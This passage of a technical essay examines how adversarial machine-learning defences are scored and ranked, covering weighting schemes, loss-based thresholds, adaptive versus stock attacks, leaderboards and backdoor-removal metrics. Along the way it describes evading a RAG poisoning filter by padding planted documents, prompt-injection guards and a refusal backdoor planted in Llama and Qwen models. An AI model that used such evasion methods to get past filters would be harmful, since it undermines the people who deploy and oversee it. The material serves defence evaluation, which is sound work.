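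Eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning filled in the questionnaire. Experts whose consistency ratio exceeded 0.1 had to revise their answers. Agreement among the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers considered strong. The researchers then averaged the experts' weights. Among the impacts, information disclosure had a weight of 0.081, tampering 0.066 and denial of service 0.024.

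The experts gave the most weight to what the attacker needs. As a result, attacks that require only query access to a model ranked as the most severe, and poisoning scored fairly low despite its impact, because the attacker must be able to write to the training data. This ranking makes sense for a company that guards its training data closely, but it is much less convincing for one that trains on whatever it finds on the web. A hospital that can't work while its scanning software is down might reasonably put denial of service first.

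Agreement among experts doesn't settle what the weights should be, especially if the experts all do the same job. The OECD handbook says that biodiversity experts, not ornithologists, should weight a biodiversity index. By the same logic, security researchers alone shouldn't decide how much accuracy to give up for security, because they rarely deal with the false alarms.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) is a risk assessment that also scores attacks, but each system's owner rates how serious a breach of integrity, privacy or availability would be for that system, so someone who knows the system makes the value judgement. The program converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. A map prepared with experts links each attack to the conditions it needs and the harm it does, and a database of published results supplies success rates. However, a severity of 1 need not mean twice the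 loss of a severity of 0.5, so the ratings still don't give a rate for trading one criterion against another.

A more basic problem with all these questionnaires is their use of the word "important". "How much more important is security than accuracy?" has no good answer unless the amounts of security and accuracy are specified. It is better to ask whether the operator would give up ten points of accuracy to stop every attack. Conjoint analysis, another method in the OECD handbook, extends this approach by asking people to choose between complete scenarios. The analyst then works out the exchange rates from their choices. For defences, each scenario could consist of an ASR, an accuracy and a price, but the method needs many respondents and many choices from each.

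### Deriving the weights from losses

An operator can also skip the question of importance and estimate what failures cost. The expected loss per input is

p × ASR × loss per successful attack + (1 − p) × error rate × loss per ordinary error + running cost

Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and the error rate is 100% minus the clean accuracy. A lower loss is better. The terms need no normalisation because they are all in the same unit.

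Suppose a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, and leave out running cost. X lowers the ASR by 50 points and raises the error rate by 8 points, so it breaks even when

p × 0.50 × 100 = (1 − p) × 0.08

This gives p of about 0.0016, or one input in 630. If attacks are rarer than that, X does more harm than good, even though it stops more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded.

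The table gives the expected loss per 1,000 inputs, counted in ordinary errors.

| Share of attacks | No defence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 59.0 | 134.0 | 72.0 | 60.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 140.0 | 169.9 | 89.9 | 109.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 949.5 | 528.7 | 269.3 | 604.5 |

When one input in 10,000 is an attack, the best choice is no defence. At one in 1,000, Y is best and X is still worse than no defence. At one in 100, X now ranks above Z.

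With running cost left out, p and the two losses affect the ranking only through one number:

R = (p × loss per successful attack) ÷ ((1 − p) × loss per ordinary error)

R is how many points of accuracy one point of ASR is worth. For any two defences, the order flips at some value of R.

| | R must exceed | Share of attacks, if an attack costs 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Z beats no defence | 0.014 | 1 in 7,000 |
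| Y beats Z | 0.043 | 1 in 2,300 |
| X beats no defence | 0.16 | 1 in 630 |
| X beats Z | 0.5 | 1 in 200 |

DER has an R of 1, and the three-term score has an R of 1 ÷ 4.5, or 0.22. X overtakes Z at an R of 0.5, which lies between the two. An operator who knows R can also calculate the weights from it. With reference amounts of 90 and 10 points, the mitigation weight should be 9R times the damage weight.

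The formula for R also shows what equal weights assume. If an attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, DER's equal weights are right when about one input in 101 is an attack. If an attack does only as much harm as one ordinary error, they are right only when half of all inputs are attacks. DER's ranking depends on some such combination of harm and attack frequency, whether or not its users believe it holds.

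The same calculation works on real measurements. The guard that Mayoral-Vilches tested lowered the ASR by 18.75 points and the share of completed tasks by 31.25 points, so it is worth having only if R exceeds 1.67. If a successful attack does as much harm as 100 failed tasks, that means more than about one task in 61 must contain an attack. CaMeL beats PromptArmor only if R exceeds 12.5. With the same harm per attack, more than one task in nine would have to contain an attack, which seems implausible for most agents. If a successful attack does as much harm as 10,000 failed tasks, which might be right for an agent with access to a bank account, an attack in one task in 800 is enough.

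Sometimes the calculation shows that the reason given for a weight isn't enough to set its value. Sun and colleagues gave recall a higher weight (0.6) than the false positive rate (0.4) because a miss usually does more harm than a wrongful exclusion. Those weights are right if a miss does 13.5 times as much harm when 10% of participants are malicious, or 1.5 times as much when half are.

The great advantage of basing the weights on losses is that people can argue about facts. An accountant could check, at least roughly, the claim that "an attack costs us about as much as 100 errors", but not the claim that "mitigation deserves 0.6". Losses are also specific to a system, so they can reflect the different needs of a bank and a photo album.

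The formula leaves out the loss from an attack that fails to reach its goal but still produces a wrong answer, as with the 15 triggered images that the model assigned to neither the attacker's class nor the true one. It also scores a rare disaster the same as frequent small losses if their averages match, though a company that the disaster would bankrupt should not consider them equal. Some losses, such as the exposure of patients' records, are hard to price.

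Repeated attempts are another difficulty. Suppose an attacker can make ten independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. An ASR of 40% then gives a 99.4% chance of success, and an ASR of 20% still gives 89.3%. Y halves the ASR compared with X, but that makes little difference against this attacker. The operator should replace the ASR with the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, and count campaigns instead of inputs.

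### The share of inputs that are attacks

The least reliable number in the formula is p. An operator can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and the successful ones may be the hardest to notice. Attackers also respond to defences. If a defence works well, they may try harder, or they may go elsewhere, which lowers p and makes the defence look like a waste of money.

The mix of cases in a test set is no guide to the weights, because whoever designs the test decides how many attacks to include. Mayoral-Vilches used 64 attack cases and 32 benign ones. The agent got 71 of the 96 right without the guard and 73 with it, but that slight advantage depends on two thirds of the cases being attacks. With equal numbers of each kind and the same success rates, the agent would have scored lower with the guard than without it.

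An operator may not need an exact p. Suppose they estimate that between one input in 1,000 and one in 20 is an attack, and that an attack does as much harm as 50 to 500 errors. R then lies between 0.05 and 26. Y is the best choice throughout this range, because Y beats Z whenever R is above 0.043. If Y were unavailable, the same estimates would be too vague to choose between X and Z, and the operator would have a good reason to find out more about p before buying either.

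### Testing how much the weights matter

The same approach of varying the weights to see when the ranking changes also works for scores without a loss formula. In the three-term score, the mitigation weight can run from 0 to 1 while the damage and cost weights stay in a 3 to 1 ratio and all three weights add up to 1.

| Mitigation weight | Order |
|---|---|
| below 0.093 | no defence, Z, Y, X |
| 0.093 to 0.166 | Z, no defence, Y, X |
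| 0.166 to 0.228 | Z, Y, no defence, X |
| 0.228 to 0.582 | Y, Z, no defence, X |
| 0.582 to 0.815 | Y, Z, X, no defence |
| above 0.815 | Y, X, Z, no defence |

Y's first place is secure, since it holds for any mitigation weight above 0.228. Z's lead over X is nearly as secure, because X overtakes Z only above 0.815. But the result that X is better than using no defence, at the original weight of 0.6, is fragile. A weight of 0.58 would reverse it, and there is no serious case for choosing 0.6 over 0.58.

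One way to vary all three weights at once is to cut the interval from 0 to 1 at two random points and use the lengths of the three pieces as the weights. This makes every possible set of weights equally likely. Scoring the defences under several thousand such sets estimates how often each comes first. For this example, the exact shares are also easy to calculate. Y comes first under 70% of all possible weights, Z under 16%, and using no defence under 14%. X never comes first, because Y dominates it, and X ranks above Z under only 3.5%.

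These percentages are not probabilities that a defence is best, and they depend on the reference amounts just as the weights do. If we divide the accuracy loss by 95 points instead of 10, Y's share rises from 70% to 94%, though Y itself has not changed. Many of the random weights are also unreasonable, such as those that give 90% of the total to compute. It is better to sweep only the weights that somebody would defend, and to state the reference amounts and the range. Here that makes the result simpler, because Y comes first whenever mitigation has a weight of at least 0.28.

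The OECD handbook recommends varying the other choices too, including the normalisation, the way of combining the terms and which quantities are included. It uses an index of technological achievement, with eight indicators and 23 countries, to show how much the weights alone can affect the results.

| Country | Equal weights | Experts dividing 100 points | AHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 |
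| United States | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Korea | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Norway | 12 | 13 | 16 |

Finland ranks first under every weighting method. Korea moves from fifth to second under AHP, where two of the eight indicators, technology exports and university enrolment, carry 46% of the weight, compared with 25% under equal weights. Readers can use a table like this to judge which ranks to take seriously, and making one for defences would take a few minutes.

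### When a good ranking still leads to bad decisions

Even when the weights rank defences correctly, an operator can end up with one that doesn't work, because many defences have a threshold that someone has to set. For example, a filter may score how suspicious each document looks and block those above the threshold. Researchers often judge such a filter by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random malicious document a higher score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, but AUROC doesn't indicate where to set the threshold.

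*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) studied what this omission can hide in systems that fetch documents from a collection to help a language model answer a question. An attacker can plant false documents in the collection, and a filter tries to remove them before the model reads them. The study ran ten defences on the same fetched documents, using four collections (general, medical, financial and legal), four kinds of attack and five random seeds.

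In the medical collection, the planted documents were typically 42 words long, shorter than at least 95% of the clean ones. The researchers padded them to normal length with shuffled words from clean documents, then tested a filter they had trained to spot planted text.

| | Original documents | Padded documents |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| Planted documents missed at the filter's own threshold | 0% | 98.6% |
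| Missed at a threshold that blocks 5% of clean documents | 0% | 32.1% |

The deployed filter stopped almost none of the padded planted documents, even though its AUROC was still high, at 0.953. It had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so padding lowered the planted documents' scores. Nearly all of them fell below the filter's threshold, but most still scored higher than most clean documents, which is all that AUROC measures. A composite score that used AUROC as its measure of mitigation would therefore barely have changed.

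A different threshold would have recovered much of this filter's performance, but in other cases no threshold could. When the researchers also removed the question that the planted documents repeated word for word, the filter's AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt, fell between these two cases. On general-knowledge documents from the original attack, deleting the repeated question cut its AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758 and raised its miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3%.

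The dramatic result in the table comes from one filter, which the researchers built themselves, and each test used only 40 questions. A different type of model trained on the same features caught all the padded documents. So the experiment shows that a high AUROC can hide a useless threshold, but not how often it does. Of the 21 published evaluations the researchers surveyed, 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold used, which suggests that readers often couldn't tell whether the threshold was useless.

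The obvious remedy is to set the threshold from the losses. If a filter thinks a document has probability q of being malicious, letting it through costs q × (loss per miss) on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q) × (loss per wrongful block). Blocking is cheaper when

q ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the loss per miss divided by the loss per wrongful block. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs 20 times as much, it is about 0.048. This is the expected-loss formula again, for one document at a time.

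Kumar and Sahaym tried this rule in 26 combinations of collection and attack. In 12 of them, a fixed threshold of 0.5, the threshold from the losses, and a version that also allowed for trust in a document's source made the same decision about every document. In two of those 12, the losses were equal, so the first two thresholds were the same. In the other ten, the filter's probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold didn't change any decisions.

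The rule helped when the filter was less certain. On padded legal documents, the expected harm per 1,000 queries fell from 4,195 to 2,585, counting each wrongly blocked document as 1. With the rule, the filter missed 3.6% of the planted documents instead of 6.3%, but it blocked 8.1% of the clean ones instead of 4.1%. On medical documents without the repeated question, harm fell from 1,600 to 900.

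Applying the same rule to RAGuard's scores on the padded legal documents cut harm much further, from 18,460 to 3,915, but by blocking so many clean documents that the researchers compare the result to a closed door. Heavy blocking gave the lowest harm in that test because planted documents were common. In a collection with few planted documents, the same threshold could easily do more harm than good.

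The rule also relies on the filter's probabilities being right. The researchers calibrated their own filter on documents of which 34.3% were malicious, but the malicious share in the tests ranged from 9.0% to 74.6%. Correcting the probabilities for the actual share did not help. Harm stayed at 0 on the medical documents and at 730 on the financial ones, and rose from 200 to 325 on the legal ones.

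## What happens to a ranking when the attacks are weak?

A stronger attack might have succeeded more often, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) of a defended model is a lower bound, and its measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Better weights and thresholds can't correct an ASR that is too low because the attack was weak.

A weak attack overstates the strength of some defences more than others. Many attacks on image classifiers measure how the classifier's output responds to small changes in the image, and use this to choose the next change. Adversarial training leaves fewer misclassified images for such an attack to find. Other defences only make the responses uninformative, so the attack misses images that would still fool the classifier. If both kinds of defence end up with the same ASR, they get the same credit in the mitigation term.

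Attacks distort a ranking most when they work well on the undefended model but a particular defence happens to obstruct them. An attack that was equally weak against every model would distort the ranking less, because its attack success rate (ASR) would also be low on the undefended model, which would shrink the measured mitigation.

### The invented defences, tested again

The ASRs for X, Y and Z came from a stock attack. Suppose somebody designs an adaptive attack for each defence. The undefended model has no defence to adapt to, so its ASR stays at 90%.

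| | Stock ASR | Adaptive ASR | Mitigation, stock | Mitigation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 45% | 50 points | 45 points |
| Y | 20% | 85% | 70 points | 5 points |
| Z | 55% | 80% | 35 points | 10 points |

The stock attack overstated X's mitigation by 5 points, Z's by 25 and Y's by 65. Most of Y's apparent protection came from obstructing that attack. The next table gives the three-term scores under two sets of weights, listed in the order mitigation, damage and cost.

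| | Stock, 0.6/0.3/0.1 | Stock, 0.8/0.15/0.05 | Adaptive, 0.6/0.3/0.1 | Adaptive, 0.8/0.15/0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.023 | 0.289 | −0.010 | 0.245 |
| Y | 0.405 | 0.591 | −0.029 | 0.013 |
| Z | 0.217 | 0.303 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| Order | Y, Z, X | Y, Z, X | Z, X, Y | X, Z, Y |

With the stock attack, both sets of weights give the same order, so an evaluator who tried both would have felt reassured. With the adaptive attacks, Y is last under both sets, but whether X or Z comes first depends on the weights.

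A full sweep of the weights would have been just as misleading. Y came first under 70% of all possible weights on the stock figures, but it never comes first on the adaptive figures, because Z now dominates it. Even Y's dominance over X, which looked like the safest claim about these defences, held only for the stock attack. Weights based on losses don't help either. If a successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, Y is worth installing on the stock figures once one input in 3,500 is an attack. On the adaptive figures, that threshold rises to about one in 250.

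### DEEPSEC

Something similar happened with DEEPSEC, a software platform Ling and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. They rewrote many published attacks and defences to fit one interface so that they could compare them consistently. They ran each attack on an undefended classifier, then showed the resulting images to the defended ones. The tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a form of adversarial training called NAT had the highest "average security" over all the attacks. They concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective.

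At the same conference, Nicholas Carlini of Google presented a poster, *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019), with five objections.

The first problem was that the attacks never targeted the defences. DEEPSEC measured only how often images that fooled one classifier also fooled another. Carlini's *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), a complaint filed on the project's GitHub page, compares a defence tested this way to a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. All existing malware would fail on that computer, but only because nobody had yet written any for it.

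Second, some of the code was wrong. DEEPSEC reported an ASR of 30.4% on MNIST for a simple attack called FGSM, while Carlini got 66% on the same model with a separate implementation. Two stronger attacks had ASRs of 75.6% and 82.4%, where earlier work had reported 100%. DEEPSEC also used a small network and 20 passes through the training data for Madry and colleagues' form of adversarial training, which needs a large network and, according to Carlini, 83 passes. This may be why DEEPSEC ranked a weaker form of adversarial training higher.

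The third objection was to DEEPSEC's use of averages, and the fourth was to its statistics, including the lack of any measure of variation. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the attack success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is enough to make many of the differences between defences meaningless. The fifth objection was that the conclusions went far beyond the evidence. Most of the defences that DEEPSEC called more or less effective gave no protection against the best attacks then known.

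In DEEPSEC's results, an attacker allowed to change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, succeeded less often than one allowed only 0.2. This should have raised suspicion even without any knowledge of the defences, because an attacker with the larger limit can also make the smaller changes, so a competent attack can't do worse. Readers can make the same check on any results that cover several limits.

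### The mean and the worst case

The objection to averages applies to many composite scores. In an invented example, four attacks each succeed 10% of the time against defence P and a fifth succeeds 90% of the time, while all five succeed 40% of the time against defence Q. P ranks higher on average because its mean attack success rate is 26%, compared with 40% for Q. But an attacker who tries all five will settle on the fifth, which succeeds 90% of the time against P.

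A mean also depends on the choice of attacks. Adding five attacks that never work would halve the mean ASR of both defences without making either safer. Such attacks can dilute MIDPUT and the average DERs for BackdoorBench in the same way. They can't dilute the worst-case ASR, because adding an attack can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

Taking the highest ASR of any single attack is better, but it can still understate the worst case. If two attacks each fool the classifier on 30% of images, and the two sets of images don't overlap, an attacker who tries both will succeed on 60%. To measure the worst case, an evaluation therefore has to count every image on which at least one attack succeeds.

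DEEPSEC's mean was even harder to interpret because it mixed attackers with different limits. Researchers usually limit how much an attacker may change an image, and measure the change in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed. As Carlini explained, a robustness of 60% in DEEPSEC described an attacker who fails 60% of the time after picking one of these limits at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%) and then a random attack of that type, which no real attacker would do.

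The DEEPSEC team answered both main complaints on GitHub. To the complaint that their attacks didn't target the defences, they replied that their paper had said from the start that its attackers were unaware of any defence. They added that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. That is true, but it's an odd reason to prefer a stock attack, which usually misses even more weaknesses. Carlini replied that if the paper was about transferred attacks, it should say so in the abstract, in the conclusion and beside every general claim. A speaker at another security conference had already cited DEEPSEC as evidence that existing defences work against attackers with full access to the model.

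In the exchange over Carlini's *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), the team agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee but argued that people also care about it in a statistical sense. For example, they said, most people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although a determined attacker can break into either. They added that the training method of Madry and colleagues is robust only to changes below a fixed size. Carlini accepted that some systems are more robust than others but said that accuracy under the strongest attack already measures this. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, the method of Madry and colleagues kept about 45% accuracy, while a defence called PixelDefend kept 9%.

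Carlini's argument is stronger. Comparing Windows versions makes sense because real attackers target both, and someone could in principle count the break-ins. DEEPSEC averaged over the attacks its team had implemented, in proportions unrelated to how often anyone uses them, so its average is not a statistic about real attacks.

Development of the DEEPSEC platform seems to have stopped in May 2019, the date of the last code change recorded by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The index also lists 15 open issues.

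### Testing the defences again

Rankings can be unreliable even when researchers use adaptive attacks on their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. The inventors had tried adaptive attacks on nearly all of them and reported that the defences held, but Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen. In most cases they reduced the accuracy under attack to that of a baseline model, which meant the defence had added no protection.

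They didn't need new techniques. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, which had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. They contacted the defences' inventors, and all but one group replied. Every group that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the fact that all thirteen failed cannot be used to estimate how many published defences fail. But they chose them before they knew the results, and reviewers at good conferences had accepted every one. Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when they retested language-model defences with adaptive attacks.

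Many papers combine a new defence with adversarial training and report that the pair beats either one alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than plain adversarial training. A score based on the original figures would have wrongly ranked them above adversarial training alone.

The opposite problem is knowing when to distrust an attack that has failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes six automatic warning signs. One appears when the attack finds an image that fools the model but discards it and returns one that doesn't. Versions of this fault affected the four most widely used Python libraries of attacks. Another appears when the attack was still improving when it stopped. A third appears when an attack fails even with no limit on how much it may alter the image. Such an attacker could replace a picture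 of a cat with a picture of a truck, so failure here is evidence of a faulty attack rather than a strong defence.

Pintor and colleagues tried the signs on seven defences, most of which earlier work had shown to be overrated, and on a model with ordinary adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy under the original attack and after they fixed its faults.

| | Original attack | Corrected attack |
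|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | 77% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 3% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 48% | 48% (no fault found) |
| Input transformations | 32% | 0% |

Adversarial training would tie for sixth place out of eight on the original figures, but it ranks first by a wide margin on the corrected ones, where the original top four all drop to 3% or less. These real defences show the same pattern as X and Y. The comparison is rough, because each figure comes from only 100 images and the models don't all share a dataset.

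A defence that shows none of the warning signs may still fall to a better attack. The signs can also be hard to act on. Pintor and colleagues ran two automated attacks on six further models, and on every model the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could alter the input. They concluded that those robustness figures might be unreliable. One of the models, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, still has an accuracy under attack of 59.53% on the main public leaderboard, and nobody has yet posted a lower figure for it there. Either the warning was a false alarm or nobody has found the better attack yet.

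### Standard attacks and public leaderboards

That leaderboard is RobustBench, and it takes nearly the opposite approach to Tramèr and colleagues. It tests every image classifier with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Its maintainers argue that adaptive tests take a lot of time and, by definition, can't be standardised. They think a fixed test is accurate enough in most cases if the leaderboard restricts which defences it admits. It has three such restrictions, because defences that break them often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The maintainers also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, partly to discourage people from designing defences around AutoAttack.

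The leaderboard ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated and shows the AutoAttack result beside it. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 included these entries.

| | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack | Rank by AutoAttack | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, larger model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | 2 | 1 |
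| MeanSparse, larger model | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 1 | 2 |
| MeanSparse, smaller model | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3 | 7 |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% | 5 | 16 |

MeanSparse would lead the list if robustness were measured with AutoAttack alone. Its clean accuracy would be slightly lower than its closest rival's and its robustness better, so the choice between them would depend on how the two measurements were weighted. Under the strongest known attacks, the rival is ahead on both, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. The top two places also swap on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse's robust accuracy falls from 44.78% to 42.25% and the other model's stays at about 42.7%.

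For 95 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, the scores under AutoAttack and under the best known attack differ by less than half a point. AutoAttack is clearly a much better test than the attacks in DEEPSEC. Some caution is still needed, because the scores also agree when nobody has tried a stronger attack, and people are more likely to try one on models near the top. The other four entries are what the mechanism would lead us to expect. The largest gap is for k-Winners-Take-All, which scores 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under the best known attack.

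### Ranking over every size of change

RobustBench still compares models at one size of change, and a model that is better at 8/255 may be worse at 12/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) proposed the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), a score that covers all sizes.

They start by running a set of attacks that look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image. For any size ε, the share of images that need a change larger than ε is the model's accuracy under attack at that size, written ρ(ε). Plotting ρ(ε) against ε gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls to zero. They then construct an imaginary best model, the defence frontier, by taking for each image the largest such distance that any model in the comparison achieved. Its curve is ρ*(ε), and

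DOI = ∫ρ(ε)dε ÷ ∫ρ*(ε)dε

with both integrals running from 0 to the size at which ρ* reaches zero. A DOI of 1 means that the model is as robust as the frontier at every size.

The area under such a curve equals the average of the distances, so the DOI can also be calculated as the model's average distance divided by the frontier's. Here is an invented example with two models and four images. An image that a model gets wrong without any change has a distance of 0.

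| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| W | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Frontier | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |

At an attack size of 2.5, W is right on three images and V on two, so W ranks first. At 3.5, V is still right on two and W on none. The DOI ranks V higher because its best images are so hard to attack.

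Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the size of the change to the images varied. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. The top ImageNet model under AutoAttack at the usual size, which led by one image in a thousand, ranked fourth by DOI.

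These figures cover a wide range of attack sizes, so they make the standard rankings look worse than they are. The CIFAR-10 ranking under ℓ∞ at the usual size, which is the one most people look at, is almost the same as the DOI ranking, with no model moving more than two places. The kind of change affects the ranking far more than its size does. The CIFAR-10 model with the best DOI under ℓ∞ is 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 (which adds up the changes to all the pixels) and 16th under ℓ2. The DOI doesn't combine the four rankings, so a defender still has to decide which kinds of change to worry about.

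One clear advantage of the DOI over min-max normalisation is that adding a defence to the comparison can't change the order of the others. The new defence may push the frontier outwards and lower their scores, but it divides them all by the same larger number.

The area doesn't remove the need for weights, however. It counts every size of change equally, from changes that nobody would notice to the largest that any model in the comparison can withstand. An operator who cares only about invisible changes might reasonably prefer W in the example. Scionis and colleagues advise choosing between two defences according to where on the curve robustness matters.

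More seriously, their attacks all rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. They acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain parts without them. A defence like Y could therefore get an excellent DOI. Covering every size of change makes the ranking more complete without strengthening the attacks.

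Their method is still useful for rejecting defences with little computation, because further searching can only lower a model's curve. Suppose a new defence has had only the shortest test, with 4,000 passes through the model per image, and its curve is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000 passes. There is no point in finishing the test, because the new defence can't catch up. But a new defence that looks better after the shortest test may only have faced a weaker attack.

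### What counts as a successful attack

Even with a strong attack, the ASR can mislead if the evaluator tests each attack on a different set of images. In DEEPSEC, an attack called LLC had an ASR of 39% against one defence, while a more powerful version called ILLC had just 16.3%. The team had tried only the images that had already fooled the undefended model, 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC, so LLC fooled the defended model about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

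With language models, evaluators also have to recognise a successful attack in free text. In a test described on a research forum, a researcher planted a backdoor in two small models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that made them answer with a fixed refusal sentence whenever the prompt contained a trigger. The researcher then tried published methods for removing it. The usual ASR for this attack counts only answers that contain the exact sentence, so a model that still refuses to help but now says "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" is counted as free of the backdoor.

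One method subtracts a pattern associated with the backdoor from the model's internal activity. Measured by exact match, it removed 95% of the backdoor's effect in the Llama model. But the model gave good answers to only 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with the 65.6% expected without the trigger, so by this stricter measure it recovered 46% of its normal performance. For the Qwen model, the figures were 75% by exact match and 28% by the stricter measure. A second method, which switches off parts of the network, seemed to remove 30% of the effect in the Llama model, but only about 1% when the researcher counted every kind of refusal.

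The faulty count also led to a worse version of the defence. The subtraction method requires choosing a layer of the network to apply it to. In the Llama model, layer 20 scored best on exact match, but nearly 70% of its answers were a slightly shortened form of the same refusal, and layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

One person ran this experiment on two small models with one simple backdoor. Another language model graded the answers, though in a hand check of 280 answers it was about as accurate as the researcher. The stricter measure also counts a bad answer to a triggered prompt as a failure whether it comes from what is left of the backdoor or from damage done while removing it. An operator who needs a working model may not care which, but a composite score that already subtracts collateral damage could count some of that damage twice.

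### Are ordinary attackers this good?

The DEEPSEC team's point about Windows can be generalised. Most attackers lack the expertise of a researcher like Nicholas Carlini. They use whatever tools they can download, and they often know little about the system they are attacking. A ranking based on the worst case might lead an operator to reject a cheap defence that would have stopped nearly every attack it faced.

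The score can take this into account. Let a be the share of attacks that are adaptive. The expected ASR against Y is then 20% + 65a points, which rises from 20% when no attacks are adaptive to 85% when all are. Y remains the best choice until a reaches about 70% with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or about 57% with weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. An operator who has good reason to expect mostly stock attacks should choose Y, even though it ranks last in the adaptive test.

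But the operator can't do this calculation without the adaptive ASR, because the stock figure alone doesn't show that Y depends on its attackers' ignorance while X hardly does. The operator also needs evidence about a, which has to come from what real attackers do.

The value of a also changes over time. Once one skilled person designs an adaptive attack and publishes the code, anybody can run it, and it becomes a stock attack. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini shows why it is futile to defend only against known attacks, using the example of a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. If an attacker has learned to undo a shift of 13, the defender can change it to 14, and the old attack will fail until the attacker changes one number. A defence like Y may suit a filter that its owner updates every week, but it is a poor choice for a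 classifier in a car that will be on the road for fifteen years.

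## Does the accuracy loss measure the damage the defence does?

Testing against stronger attacks corrects the mitigation term of a score, but the collateral damage term can be wrong too. DER and MIDPUT both measure damage as clean accuracy before the defence minus clean accuracy after it. For a backdoor defence, the "before" model is the backdoored one, and its accuracy may already be low because of the poisoned examples or poor training. A defence that retrains the model can repair some of this, and the repair offsets whatever damage the defence does. The measured loss is then too small and can even be negative.

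### A twin that was never poisoned

Xu and colleagues use a control to measure the damage the defence itself does. For each backdoored model, they train a twin with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but without the poisoned examples, then apply the same defence to both. The twin has no backdoor to remove, so any accuracy it loses is damage the defence does to a clean model. They call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted when weighing its contents.

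BackdoorBench does not allow an attack with no poisoned images, so most twins had ten among their 50,000 training images. The researchers accepted a twin only if the attack succeeded on it less than 5% of the time. They later bypassed the restriction and trained some twins with no poisoned images, which changed the twin's loss by at most 0.35 points.

The method needs four accuracies. The values below are averages over eleven runs on CIFAR-10, with fine-tuning as the defence against BadNets, an attack whose trigger is a small patch.

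| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 91.64% | 90.63% | 1.01 points |
| Twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 points |

The reported loss, which is the one a benchmark shows, splits into two parts:

reported loss = twin's loss + remainder

1.01 = 0.13 + 0.88

The remainder is the extra accuracy the model loses to the defence because it was poisoned. This loss may not come entirely from removing the backdoor, because the two models also started about two points apart in accuracy, which affects how much each can lose.

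### Three attacks with under-trained models

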